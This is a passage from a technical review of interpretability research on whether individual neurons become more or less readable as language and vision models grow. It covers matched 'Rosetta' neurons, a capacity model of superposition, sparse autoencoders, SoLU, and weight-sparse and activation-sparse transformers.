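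These results describe the best neurons for each feature, which gives larger models an advantage. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, so a search is more likely to find a good match by luck. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) instead drew 1,000 neurons at random from each model size, used three of the same collections of features, and found the opposite trend. For each neuron, the researchers found the feature it responded to most distinctively, then compared the neuron's scores on text with that feature to its scores on all the text. The difference shrank as models grew.

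Both results can be true, because a larger model can have a better French neuron while its typical neuron becomes less selective. In the random sample, however, a neuron with one clear meaning would still get a low score if that meaning were missing from the list, and larger models probably have more such neurons.

A neuron that does very well on a probe may also respond to other things. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet such titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section titles. The F1 score was high despite this because the negative examples were drawn at random from text other than paper titles, where section titles are rare.

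They also found that a single clear neuron can matter much less in a larger model. Setting one French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised its loss (prediction error) on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same kind of change raised the loss by only 0.2%.

### Counting neurons that detect single words

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted one simple kind of clear neuron in OPT, a family of Meta language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either active or exactly zero. They called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. Most detectors responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

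Larger models had more token detectors, and the largest, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351. This is good evidence that the number of clear neurons can grow with model size, because token detectors are defined by both what they respond to and what they ignore. Still, only about one in 440 of the largest model's roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons is a token detector.

Voita and colleagues also found more "dead" neurons in larger models, meaning neurons that never activated in a test on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the test. Dead neurons lower the share of readable neurons, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that more neurons have mixed meanings.

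### Neurons that turn up in separately trained models

Researchers can also find clear neurons without a list of features by looking for neurons that recur across networks. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) found neurons that behave alike in vision models with different designs and training, and called them Rosetta neurons. If two separately trained networks both have a neuron that fires on the same inputs, the shared behavior probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run.

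Neurons that recur across separately trained models tend to be readable. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of GPT-2 that started from different random weights. Of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2-medium model, it found 1,253 whose activations closely matched those of a neuron in each of the other versions. Most had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, for example, and one responded to medical text.

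In 2026, Dravid and colleagues counted Rosetta neurons across a wide range of model sizes. They ran the same inputs through two models of similar size and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron's highest correlation was with the other.

For language, they compared models with up to about 30 billion parameters from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), using about 10 million tokens of text. Two models can divide the same text into different tokens, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model and matched its neurons to those of OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio models with up to about 5 billion parameters.

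In every comparison, the number of matched neurons R grew roughly as a power of the number of neurons N:

R = cNᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

An exponent below 1 means that the number of matched neurons grows while their share of the total shrinks. Their share would stay constant if the exponent were 1. The curves fit very closely, with R² around 0.99, but some cover only three model sizes, and three points can easily lie close to a curve.

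A larger network has more neurons that could match, so the researchers checked whether size alone could produce the trend. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with size. When they shuffled one model's activations so that the activations no longer corresponded to the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without a clear trend. The matches in trained networks therefore depend on what the networks have learned.

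The best-controlled comparison uses only Pythia. The researchers matched two versions of each model that differed in their random starting point. Every size was trained on the same number of tokens, about 300 billion, and the table gives the counts at the end of training.

| Pythia model | Neurons | Matched neurons | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
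| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest but only 10 times as many matches. The fitted exponent is 0.68, but it ranges from about 0.5 to 1.0 between neighbouring sizes. Few comparisons of vision or language models isolate the effect of size this well, though even the largest model here is small.

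Training these models for longer did not have the same effect as adding neurons. After about 50 billion tokens, further training hardly changed the number of matches at any size. Earlier in training, the count could fall. The largest of the five models had 9,770 matches after 2 billion tokens but 3,787 after 21 billion. This resembles the ResNet-50 whose machine score peaked after its first pass through the data, perhaps because both networks learned simple features first and replaced some of them later.

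The count does not always rise with model size. DINOv3 showed no steady trend, and Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is its added training objective, which keeps its internal representations close to earlier ones. The 2024 comparison of GPT-2 models found fewer shared neurons in the larger model, with 1,253 in GPT-2 medium and about 1,530 in GPT-2 small (4.16% of its 36,864 neurons). That study required a match to beat a random baseline by a fixed amount, while the 2026 study set no minimum correlation. Whether the number of shared neurons rises may therefore depend on how close a match has to be.

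### Why the count might grow more slowly than the network

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a mathematical model in which features compete for clean neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) had presented a similar idea, in which features compete for a total capacity limited by the number of dimensions.

The newer model ranks features by importance, meaning how much the network gains from representing each one clearly. It assumes that the importance of the feature at rank r is

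w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β greater than 1.

If β is 2, for example, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. The model also assumes that features always outnumber neurons, so superposition never disappears.

A feature's isolation score, s_r, is the variance the feature contributes to the activation of the neuron that carries it most cleanly, divided by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means three quarters of that neuron's variance comes from the feature. A score of 0 means no single neuron isolates the feature, though the network may still represent it across many neurons.

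The model then treats training as a search for the scores that make the total benefit as large as possible within a fixed budget:

maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN.

The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since cleaning up a very noisy feature helps more than cleaning up one that is already clear. The budget grows in proportion to N because the total variance of the activations does, and κ is a constant.

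At the best allocation, the network cannot gain by moving a little isolation from one feature to another. The benefit of a little extra isolation, w_r/(1 + s_r), must therefore be the same for every feature that gets any. Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation runs out. There s is 0, so the common value is the importance of feature r₀. Setting the two equal gives

(1 + s_r) = w_r/w_r₀ = (r₀/r)^β

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1, for features ranked above the cutoff.

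All later features get a score of 0. To find the cutoff, add up the scores and set the total equal to the budget. Treating rank as continuous and integrating from 1 to r₀ gives

κN = r₀^β/(β − 1) − βr₀/(β − 1) + 1.

For a large network the first term dominates, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

The last step is to count the features that are clean enough to produce a match. Suppose that a feature needs a score of at least τ. It then has to satisfy

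r ≤ r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β).

This limit is a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of matched neurons also grows as N^(1/β). In the model, τ is above 1, so a matching feature accounts for more than half of its neuron's variance, and two such features cannot share a neuron. Since β is greater than 1, the count grows more slowly than the network. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

When β is 2 and κ is 1, the budget equation simplifies to N = (r₀ − 1)². The cutoff is then at rank 101 with 10,000 neurons and at rank 1,001 with 1 million. The table uses a matching threshold of 3.

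| | 10,000 neurons | 1 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of feature 50 | 3.1 | 400 |
| Isolation of feature 200 | 0 | 24 |
| Isolation of feature 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Features above the threshold | 50 | 500 |
| Matched share of neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The larger network has 100 times as many neurons but only 10 times as many matches. Much of the extra capacity goes to features that were already clear, such as feature 50. The model therefore predicts that matched neurons will become more selective as networks grow, while the rest stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

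The model fits the counts, but this is weak evidence for it because nobody measured β independently. The researchers also simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted exponents, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulation therefore shows that the matching method can find isolated features, but not that real networks divide their capacity this way.

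The budget is also questionable because it does not limit how much one feature can take. With β at 2, the most important feature takes about 60% of the budget of any large network, so a single neuron would carry more than half of all the activation variance. If isolation scores had a fixed maximum, the surplus from the top features would go to features further down the list, and both the cutoff and the number of matches would grow in proportion to N. The predicted decline in share therefore depends on scores having no maximum, which may not be true of real networks.

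### How the average can fall while clear neurons multiply

The measured exponents imply that larger models have more matched neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. The largest language model in the study has about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest. With an exponent of 0.6, it would have 50^0.6, or about 10.5, times as many matched neurons, and their share would be about a fifth of the smallest model's. With an exponent of 0.5, it would have about 7 times as many, and the share would be about a seventh of the smallest model's. With 0.7, it would have about 15 times as many, and the share would be just under a third of the smallest model's.

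The next table uses invented scores to show how this could affect an average explanation score, assuming that the clear neurons are the matched ones and make up 10% of the small model.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Clear neurons | 4,000 | 41,800 |
| Share that are clear | 10% | 2.1% |
| Average score of clear neurons | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average score of the rest | 0.10 | 0.10 |
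| Average over all neurons | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The large model has over ten times as many clear neurons as the small one. Its clear neurons are also clearer, and its other neurons are no worse. The average correlation across all neurons still falls by about a quarter, because clear neurons make up a smaller share of the total. To keep the average at 0.15, the clear neurons would have to average about 2.5, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain about 100 clear ones if drawn from the small model and 21 if drawn from the large one.

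OpenAI's finding that scores fall in larger language models is therefore compatible with a growing number of readable neurons. This does not show that the falling share of readable neurons caused the lower scores. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the same model for which OpenAI published explanations and scores. Combining the two sets of results would show whether matched neurons have higher scores, but the 2026 paper does not report this.

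The same argument is weaker for the forced-choice task in vision, where most units score fairly well. Suppose clear units score 95% and the rest score 80%. If the clear share falls from 10% to 2%, the average falls only from 81.5% to 80.3%. The 2023 comparison of nine networks could not have detected such a small change. The differences among the 835 machine-scored vision models came mainly from their tails of unreadable units. Those differences are too large to be explained by a smaller share of clear units unless the other units also got worse.

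### Do the shared neurons become clearer?

For language models, Dravid and colleagues tested the predicted polarization by looking at which tokens a neuron promotes or suppresses. When an MLP neuron fires, it adds a particular vector to the residual stream. The researchers measured the similarity between this vector and the output vector for every token in the vocabulary, then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and high when a few values lie far from the rest, so a high value suggests that the neuron affects a small set of tokens.

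In Pythia, average kurtosis rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. This fits the prediction, but kurtosis is an imperfect measure of legibility. For example, a neuron that fires only on French text might promote thousands of French words and get a low score. To compare language and vision models on the same measure, the researchers also calculated the kurtosis of the values that enter each neuron's nonlinearity, which depends on how the neuron responds to inputs, not on which tokens it promotes. Matched neurons again became more selective as models grew, in both Pythia and OpenCLIP.

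A few extreme neurons can also have a large effect on average kurtosis. If a neuron's vector is equally similar to the vectors of 10 tokens out of 50,000 and has no similarity to the rest, its excess kurtosis is about 5,000. With 100 tokens, it is about 500. The average could therefore rise because a few matched neurons became very selective. A median, or the share of neurons above some threshold, would show whether the change is widespread.

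For OpenCLIP, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether neurons were monosemantic. GPT-5.4 received the 20 images that activated each neuron most, with maps of where the neuron was active, and decided whether a single visual feature explained them all. The researchers tested five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 others at each model size. As models grew, GPT-5.4 judged more of the matched neurons to be monosemantic and fewer of the others. The same happened in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models.

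The other neurons are the great majority, so their decline lowers the average. In the invented example, their score stayed at 0.10. If they also become harder to read, the average score in a random sample will fall more steeply than in that example.

To check the judge, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten new images for each of 500 OpenCLIP neurons and asked it to predict which ones would activate the neuron. Five activated the neuron strongly, and five were random images from the bottom half of its activation range. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it had learned something real about the neurons. However, the check covered only one model size. If larger models have more abstract features, GPT-5.4 might recognise them less often and wrongly judge their neurons polysemantic. This could exaggerate the decline among unmatched neurons but would not explain the rise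 among matched ones.

### A neuron for JavaScript

Larger models also had more specialised matched neurons. Dravid and colleagues sorted the text that most strongly activated each neuron into five categories. In larger Pythia models, more of this text was code and mathematics and less was general prose and conversation, even though all the models had trained on the same mixture of data. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such shift. The capacity model predicts the shift in matched neurons if specialised features are less important overall and get their own neurons only in larger networks.

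One matched neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to JavaScript. To test it, the researchers took a public collection of code in six languages and ranked every function by the neuron's average activation. They selected the highest-ranked functions until they had about 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The table gives the F1 of this selection and of several alternatives.

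| Method of selecting JavaScript | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.06 |
| Unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript | 0.09 |
| Statistical filter fitted to examples of JavaScript | 0.83 |
| Asking the Pythia model to name the language | 0.98 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 |

A single neuron did as well as prompting the whole model, and the researchers had found it without using any of this collection. They picked both neurons the same way, from the text that activated each one most. The unmatched neuron's top examples looked like JavaScript, but it also responded to PHP and other web code.

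This is an impressive result for one neuron, but it shows less about matched neurons in general because the researchers tested only one neuron of each kind, in one model. The collection also contained only code, so the test could not show whether the neuron responds to something unrelated in ordinary prose. Such a test can miss a lot, as in the case of the neuron for paper titles, which had an F1 above 0.95.

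### Matched neurons and clear neurons

A neuron can be clear without having a match. If one model has a single neuron for capital letters and another splits that role among several narrower neurons, some of those clear neurons will have no match. Requiring two neurons to be each other's best match also excludes near-duplicates, since only one of several similar neurons can be in a pair. Allowing more matches per neuron raised the counts but left the exponents in a similar range, so near-duplicates probably don't explain the slow growth. Splitting is harder to rule out, and it could make the number of clear neurons grow faster than the number of matched ones.

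A matched neuron can also be unclear. Two models might mix the same features, perhaps because those features often occur together. Since the 2026 study set no minimum correlation, some pairs may match only loosely. In Pythia-160M, 8.6% of neurons matched between two versions of the model, compared with 1.26% in the same architecture with the stricter 2024 method.

Matched neurons seem to be important. When Dravid and colleagues set 2,672 of them to zero in Pythia-160M, about 7% of its neurons, the model's predictions became much worse. Setting the same number of unmatched neurons to zero in the same layers did far less damage. An auditor of that model could therefore learn more from the matched neurons than their small share suggests. However, the experiment covered only one model size, and a readable neuron in a larger model may have much less effect on its own, as with the French neurons.

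No people rated the neurons in the 2026 study, so the claim that matched neurons become clearer as models grow rests on kurtosis and GPT-5.4's judgments. A direct test would give people the forced-choice or intruder task with matched and unmatched neurons from several sizes of one model family. It would need to sample the two groups separately, because a random sample from the largest models would contain too few matched neurons to show whether they were clearer.

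## Sparse features and networks trained to have clearer neurons

Counting clear neurons assumes that the neuron is the right unit to read. Some researchers have dropped that assumption and looked for clearer directions inside trained models. Others have kept reading neurons but changed the model so that more features have their own neuron. Both groups have found units that are much easier to read than ordinary neurons, but these units have drawbacks, and few of the experiments compared models of different sizes.

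### Directions that GPT-4 can explain

A direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations. If one neuron fires on French and Korean text and another fires equally strongly on Korean alone, subtracting the second from the first gives a direction that tracks French. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for explainable directions like this, using a procedure that Atkinson and Feucht describe.

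The search begins with a random direction. GPT-4 explains the direction as it would a neuron, then simulates its activations from the explanation. The direction's real activation on a token is u·h, where u is the direction and h is the list of neuron activations. The researchers hold the simulated activations fixed and adjust u to raise their correlation with u·h. GPT-4 then explains the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

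The directions' average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, is better than about 98.5% of neurons achieved with the original method.

If the simulated activations are held fixed, the best u is the one that linear regression would find when predicting them from the layer's neurons. The search therefore finds concepts that GPT-4 can describe and that a weighted sum of neurons can track. Layer 10 clearly contains such concepts, even though its individual neurons score low. But because the search avoids anything GPT-4 cannot explain, 0.718 is a poor estimate of how readable the layer is as a whole. The search also covered only one layer of one model, so it provides no evidence about how model size affects readability.

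### Neurons and sparse features in language models

Sparse autoencoders are a fairer test because they are not trained to produce legible features. If people find dictionary features clearer than neurons, it is not because anyone selected the features for clarity.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionary features with neurons in their one-layer language model. A human rater who did not know which units were neurons gave the features much higher interpretability scores. The features also did better in an automated test, in which a language model wrote explanations and then predicted activations from them.

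One of the features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Reading the model's neurons would not have revealed it. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only in one of them. The neuron whose activity matched the feature's most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, also learned a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

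The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features and found the neurons much less interpretable. In an automated comparison of 100 random neurons and 100 random features, Claude 3 Opus explained and predicted the features significantly better.

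Sparse features were therefore clearer than neurons in both a tiny model and a large one. However, neither study compared several sizes of the same kind of model, so the results do not show how the clarity of features or neurons changes with model size, or whether the gap between them widens. The two models differ in nearly everything, and Anthropic used different language models to score their features and neurons. The "scaling" in the 2024 title means applying the method to a bigger model with bigger dictionaries.

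The features' names can also make them seem clearer than they are. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to calling one of them "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only when the feature is strongly active. The problem is milder for the Arabic feature, where Arabic script accounts for 98% of the strongest activations but only 25% of the weakest.

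### Conflicting results for image models

Findings differ on whether the same approach helps in vision. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) found directions that were clearer than neurons. A year later, Zimmermann and colleagues, again including Klindt, used their Machine Interpretability Score to compare sparse autoencoder features with neurons and found no systematic gain.

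Klindt and colleagues studied an early layer of 256 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They used K-means to find directions, grouping images with similar patterns of activation and taking the centre of each group as a direction. For each neuron and direction, they took the five images that activated it most and measured how similar those images looked, using the LPIPS similarity measure. The K-means directions scored higher than the neurons and the directions from four other methods, including a sparse autoencoder.

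The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The clear gain in 2023 came from K-means, and the sparse autoencoder did worse, so a study that tested only autoencoders could easily have found less improvement. The studies also used different measures. Klindt and colleagues considered using accuracy on the forced-choice task, which the Machine Interpretability Score estimates, but found that it was often already at its maximum. This measure can therefore miss improvements in units that are already fairly readable.

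K-means may also have had an advantage on the 2023 measure because it groups images that produce similar activations, and in an early layer such images tend to look alike. The top images for a K-means direction would then resemble one another almost automatically. The gain was largest when the researchers measured similarity by colour and smaller when they used object categories. It was also about the same with 128, 256 or 512 directions. If the benefit came from giving crowded features more directions, 512 should have done better than 128.

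In tests on ResNet-50, people scored 5 to 9 points higher with learned directions than with neurons, which suggests that some gain in vision is real. The gain is much smaller than in language models, perhaps because neurons in vision models are already more readable.

### Softmax linear units

It might be easier to prevent mixing during training than to undo it afterwards. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic by changing the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. Their function, SoLU, is

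SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with most going to the largest values. Each value is then multiplied by its share. If one of four neurons has a value of 4 and the others are at 0, the strong neuron keeps about 3.8. If a signal of the same length is spread evenly, with 2 in each neuron, each gets a quarter share and drops to 0.5. A feature therefore loses three quarters of its strength when spread over four neurons but very little when it has its own, so training favors lining features up with neurons.

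Models with SoLU performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, since a model that cannot share neurons between features can represent fewer features.

The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, after the SoLU. SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. But the rescaling also weakens the incentive. The softmax in SoLU divides all of a layer's activations by the same number, which doesn't affect the LayerNorm's output, so the model computes exactly what it would with x × eˣ in place of SoLU. Researchers inspect the activations from before the LayerNorm, where a spread-out feature can look faint even though the LayerNorm then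 returns it to a useful size. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that SoLU may make some features clearer while hiding others.

To test how readable the neurons were, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each one, usually looking at 20 passages that strongly activated it. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each came from.

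| Model | Interpretable, ordinary activation function | Interpretable, SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

The ordinary models provide one of the few tests in which people judged whether neuron readability changes with the size of a language model. The share of readable neurons hardly changed between the one-layer and 64-layer models, whereas OpenAI's explanation scores fell steeply with size. However, with 60 neurons per model, each percentage is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate decline. The raters also judged only the strongest activations, while OpenAI's scores depend on weaker ones too.

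The SoLU models did get worse at the largest size, and the drop from about 60% to 42% is probably more than sampling noise. Elhage and colleagues had the impression that neurons in the largest model represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, and they suggest this may explain the drop. They also saw neurons split as models grew, with one neuron for hexadecimal numbers replaced by separate neurons for particular characters. Alternatively, they suggest that SoLU may work less well in very deep models for reasons to do with training.

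They later became more pessimistic about the rating method, because further experiments suggested that a neuron's top examples are a poor guide to its weaker activations, especially in models designed to have clear top activations, such as SoLU models. The 60% is therefore better read as the share of neurons that have one clear meaning when they activate strongly, some of which may have several other meanings when they activate weakly.

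Changing the activation function also raised OpenAI's explanation scores when Bills and colleagues tried it in 2023.

### Transformers with very few connections

Limiting the connections between neurons is another way to discourage mixing. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes this approach from methods like SoLU. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally, while weight sparsity means most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to few other parts of the model.

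In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was left. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections, so training discourages it.

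For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task while everything else was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, which it does with a circuit of nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the matching mark.

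A circuit in the model counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues also found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. People who hoped for clearer neurons in larger models expected this, but the wider model also had fewer connections per neuron. The researchers measured the size of circuits and did not test how well people could read a randomly chosen neuron at each model size.

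Not all the neurons in these models are clear. Some neurons in the circuits had other meanings elsewhere in the training text, and for harder tasks the model often spread a concept over several neurons that also did other things. Neuronpedia shows an MLP neuron with two meanings, which activates most negatively on the Python function "sorted" and most positively on the keyword "for". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, which are single connections, can also be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

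A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, using linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The test used small models and simple tasks, but it suggests that researchers could use sparse models to study ordinary ones.

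### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits activations instead of weights and, unlike most earlier work, compares models of different widths. Its small language models have five layers and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In each MLP layer of the main model, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons keep their activations on any token, and the rest are set to zero, so on average a neuron can be active on at most about one token in 1,000.

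In the legibility test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the examples that most activated that neuron. It then used the description to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
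| Ordinary, same prediction error as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The sparse model scored 0.2 higher than an ordinary model with the same number of neurons, so width cannot explain its large advantage. A manual check of 20 random neurons in the sparse model found a specific concept for every one. One responded to words about planning, such as "brainstorm", and another to the moral at the end of a story.

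The three ordinary models had the same depth, training data and random seed, and their score rose by about 0.10 as the layers became 32 times wider. This supports the idea that features have less need to share neurons in wider layers. But each width was trained only once, and children's stories are an unusually favourable case. Their range of words and ideas is limited, so a wider layer may come close to having a neuron for every useful feature. Text from the whole internet has many rare features, and a layer might never have enough neurons for them all.

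The scoring probably favours the sparse model somewhat. Nearly all of its neurons fire rarely, and balanced tests like this one tend to miss overly broad descriptions of such neurons. But a gap of 0.2 seems too large to come from this bias alone, and the manual check also favours the sparse model.

The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match the prediction error of an ordinary model with 1,024, so it used eight times as many MLP weights for the same performance. To estimate the trade-off more generally, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted the formula

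prediction error = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the MLP layers as a multiple of 256 and K is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider brings it back down. That is a modest price compared with the one for weight-sparse models. But nobody knows whether it stays modest in models thousands of times larger, and layers that are both very wide and very sparse also waste neurons. With 16,384 neurons and K at 8, almost 23% of neurons were dead.

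### The case against the neuron

These experiments are a strong argument that trends in how readable single neurons are tell us little about how understandable a model is. Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from a second experiment with the same model, in which Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse model's 8,192-neuron layers. The smaller layer reproduced the larger one's output with an error of only about 8% of its variance, but its neurons were thoroughly mixed. One combined four unrelated neurons from the original, including one that helps predict parts of the body and one that helps predict expressions of time.

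Two layers can therefore do nearly the same thing even if only one has clear neurons. OpenAI's falling scores could likewise come from larger models packing their features more tightly.

In the experiment, each original neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the small layer, so the features were spread out but still fairly concentrated. Each neuron in the small layer drew mainly on about 150 originals, but this figure adds little to the first. There were eight times as many originals as small-layer neurons, so 20 links from each original give each small-layer neuron an average of 160. Features that often occurred together also tended to end up in the same neurons, so some mixtures may look more coherent than random ones would.

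However, this argument shows only that unclear neurons can hide clear features, not that larger models have features as clear as those of smaller ones. The small layer was imitating a layer that its designers had forced to be sparse, and an ordinary large model may have no equally tidy counterpart. To support the optimistic reading, researchers would have to show that larger models are as legible as smaller ones when studied through a better unit than the neuron. The comparisons of neurons with sparse features did not test this.

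### What sparse features leave out

Sparse features are also an imperfect replacement for neurons, because an autoencoder reconstructs only part of a layer's activity. Researchers who trace a model's behaviour through these features have to include the rest as an error term that nobody can interpret. Tracing it through neurons requires no error term, because their activations are exactly what the model computes.

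The size of the dictionary is another problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a dictionary with fewer entries than there are concepts must either omit some concepts or mix them. A dictionary with too many contains duplicates or entries that never fire. Nobody knows the right number for a real model. This matters for any comparison of model sizes, because the features depend on the dictionary size researchers choose for each model, whereas the architecture fixes the number of neurons.

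Zhang and Wang also evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features accounting for the largest shares of activation were less interpretable than the others and more often duplicated one another. In the median autoencoder, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on a given input, out of dictionaries with between 4,000 and 128,000 features. A random sample of features, such as the 100 that Anthropic tested in Claude 3 Sonnet, will include few or none of these dominant features, so its average score may overstate how much of the model's activity people can read.

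An autoencoder can also find clear features that differ from the ones the model uses. Researchers can check this directly in the sparse model trained on children's stories, because they know which neurons produce each layer's output. Korznikov and colleagues gave an autoencoder the right number of entries and the right number of active entries per token. On average, the closest match to a neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, a related network that predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the output from itself, reached 0.709.

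Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give another reason to prefer transcoders. A sparse autoencoder's feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it is hard to trace how an MLP layer computes the feature from earlier features, even if the feature itself is easy to name.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers at Transluce, which described every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, have argued that the field abandoned neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse features in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

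Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the units with the largest contributions, and fixed all the others at their average activations. A good circuit preserves the preference when it runs alone, and removing it destroys the preference.

Two changes made neurons competitive with sparse features. The first was to use the activations just after the MLP nonlinearity, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP layers, even though no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of those outputs separately. The second was to estimate contributions with a better method, RelP, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the given input. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough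 for nearly perfect results, roughly as few as with sparse features. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

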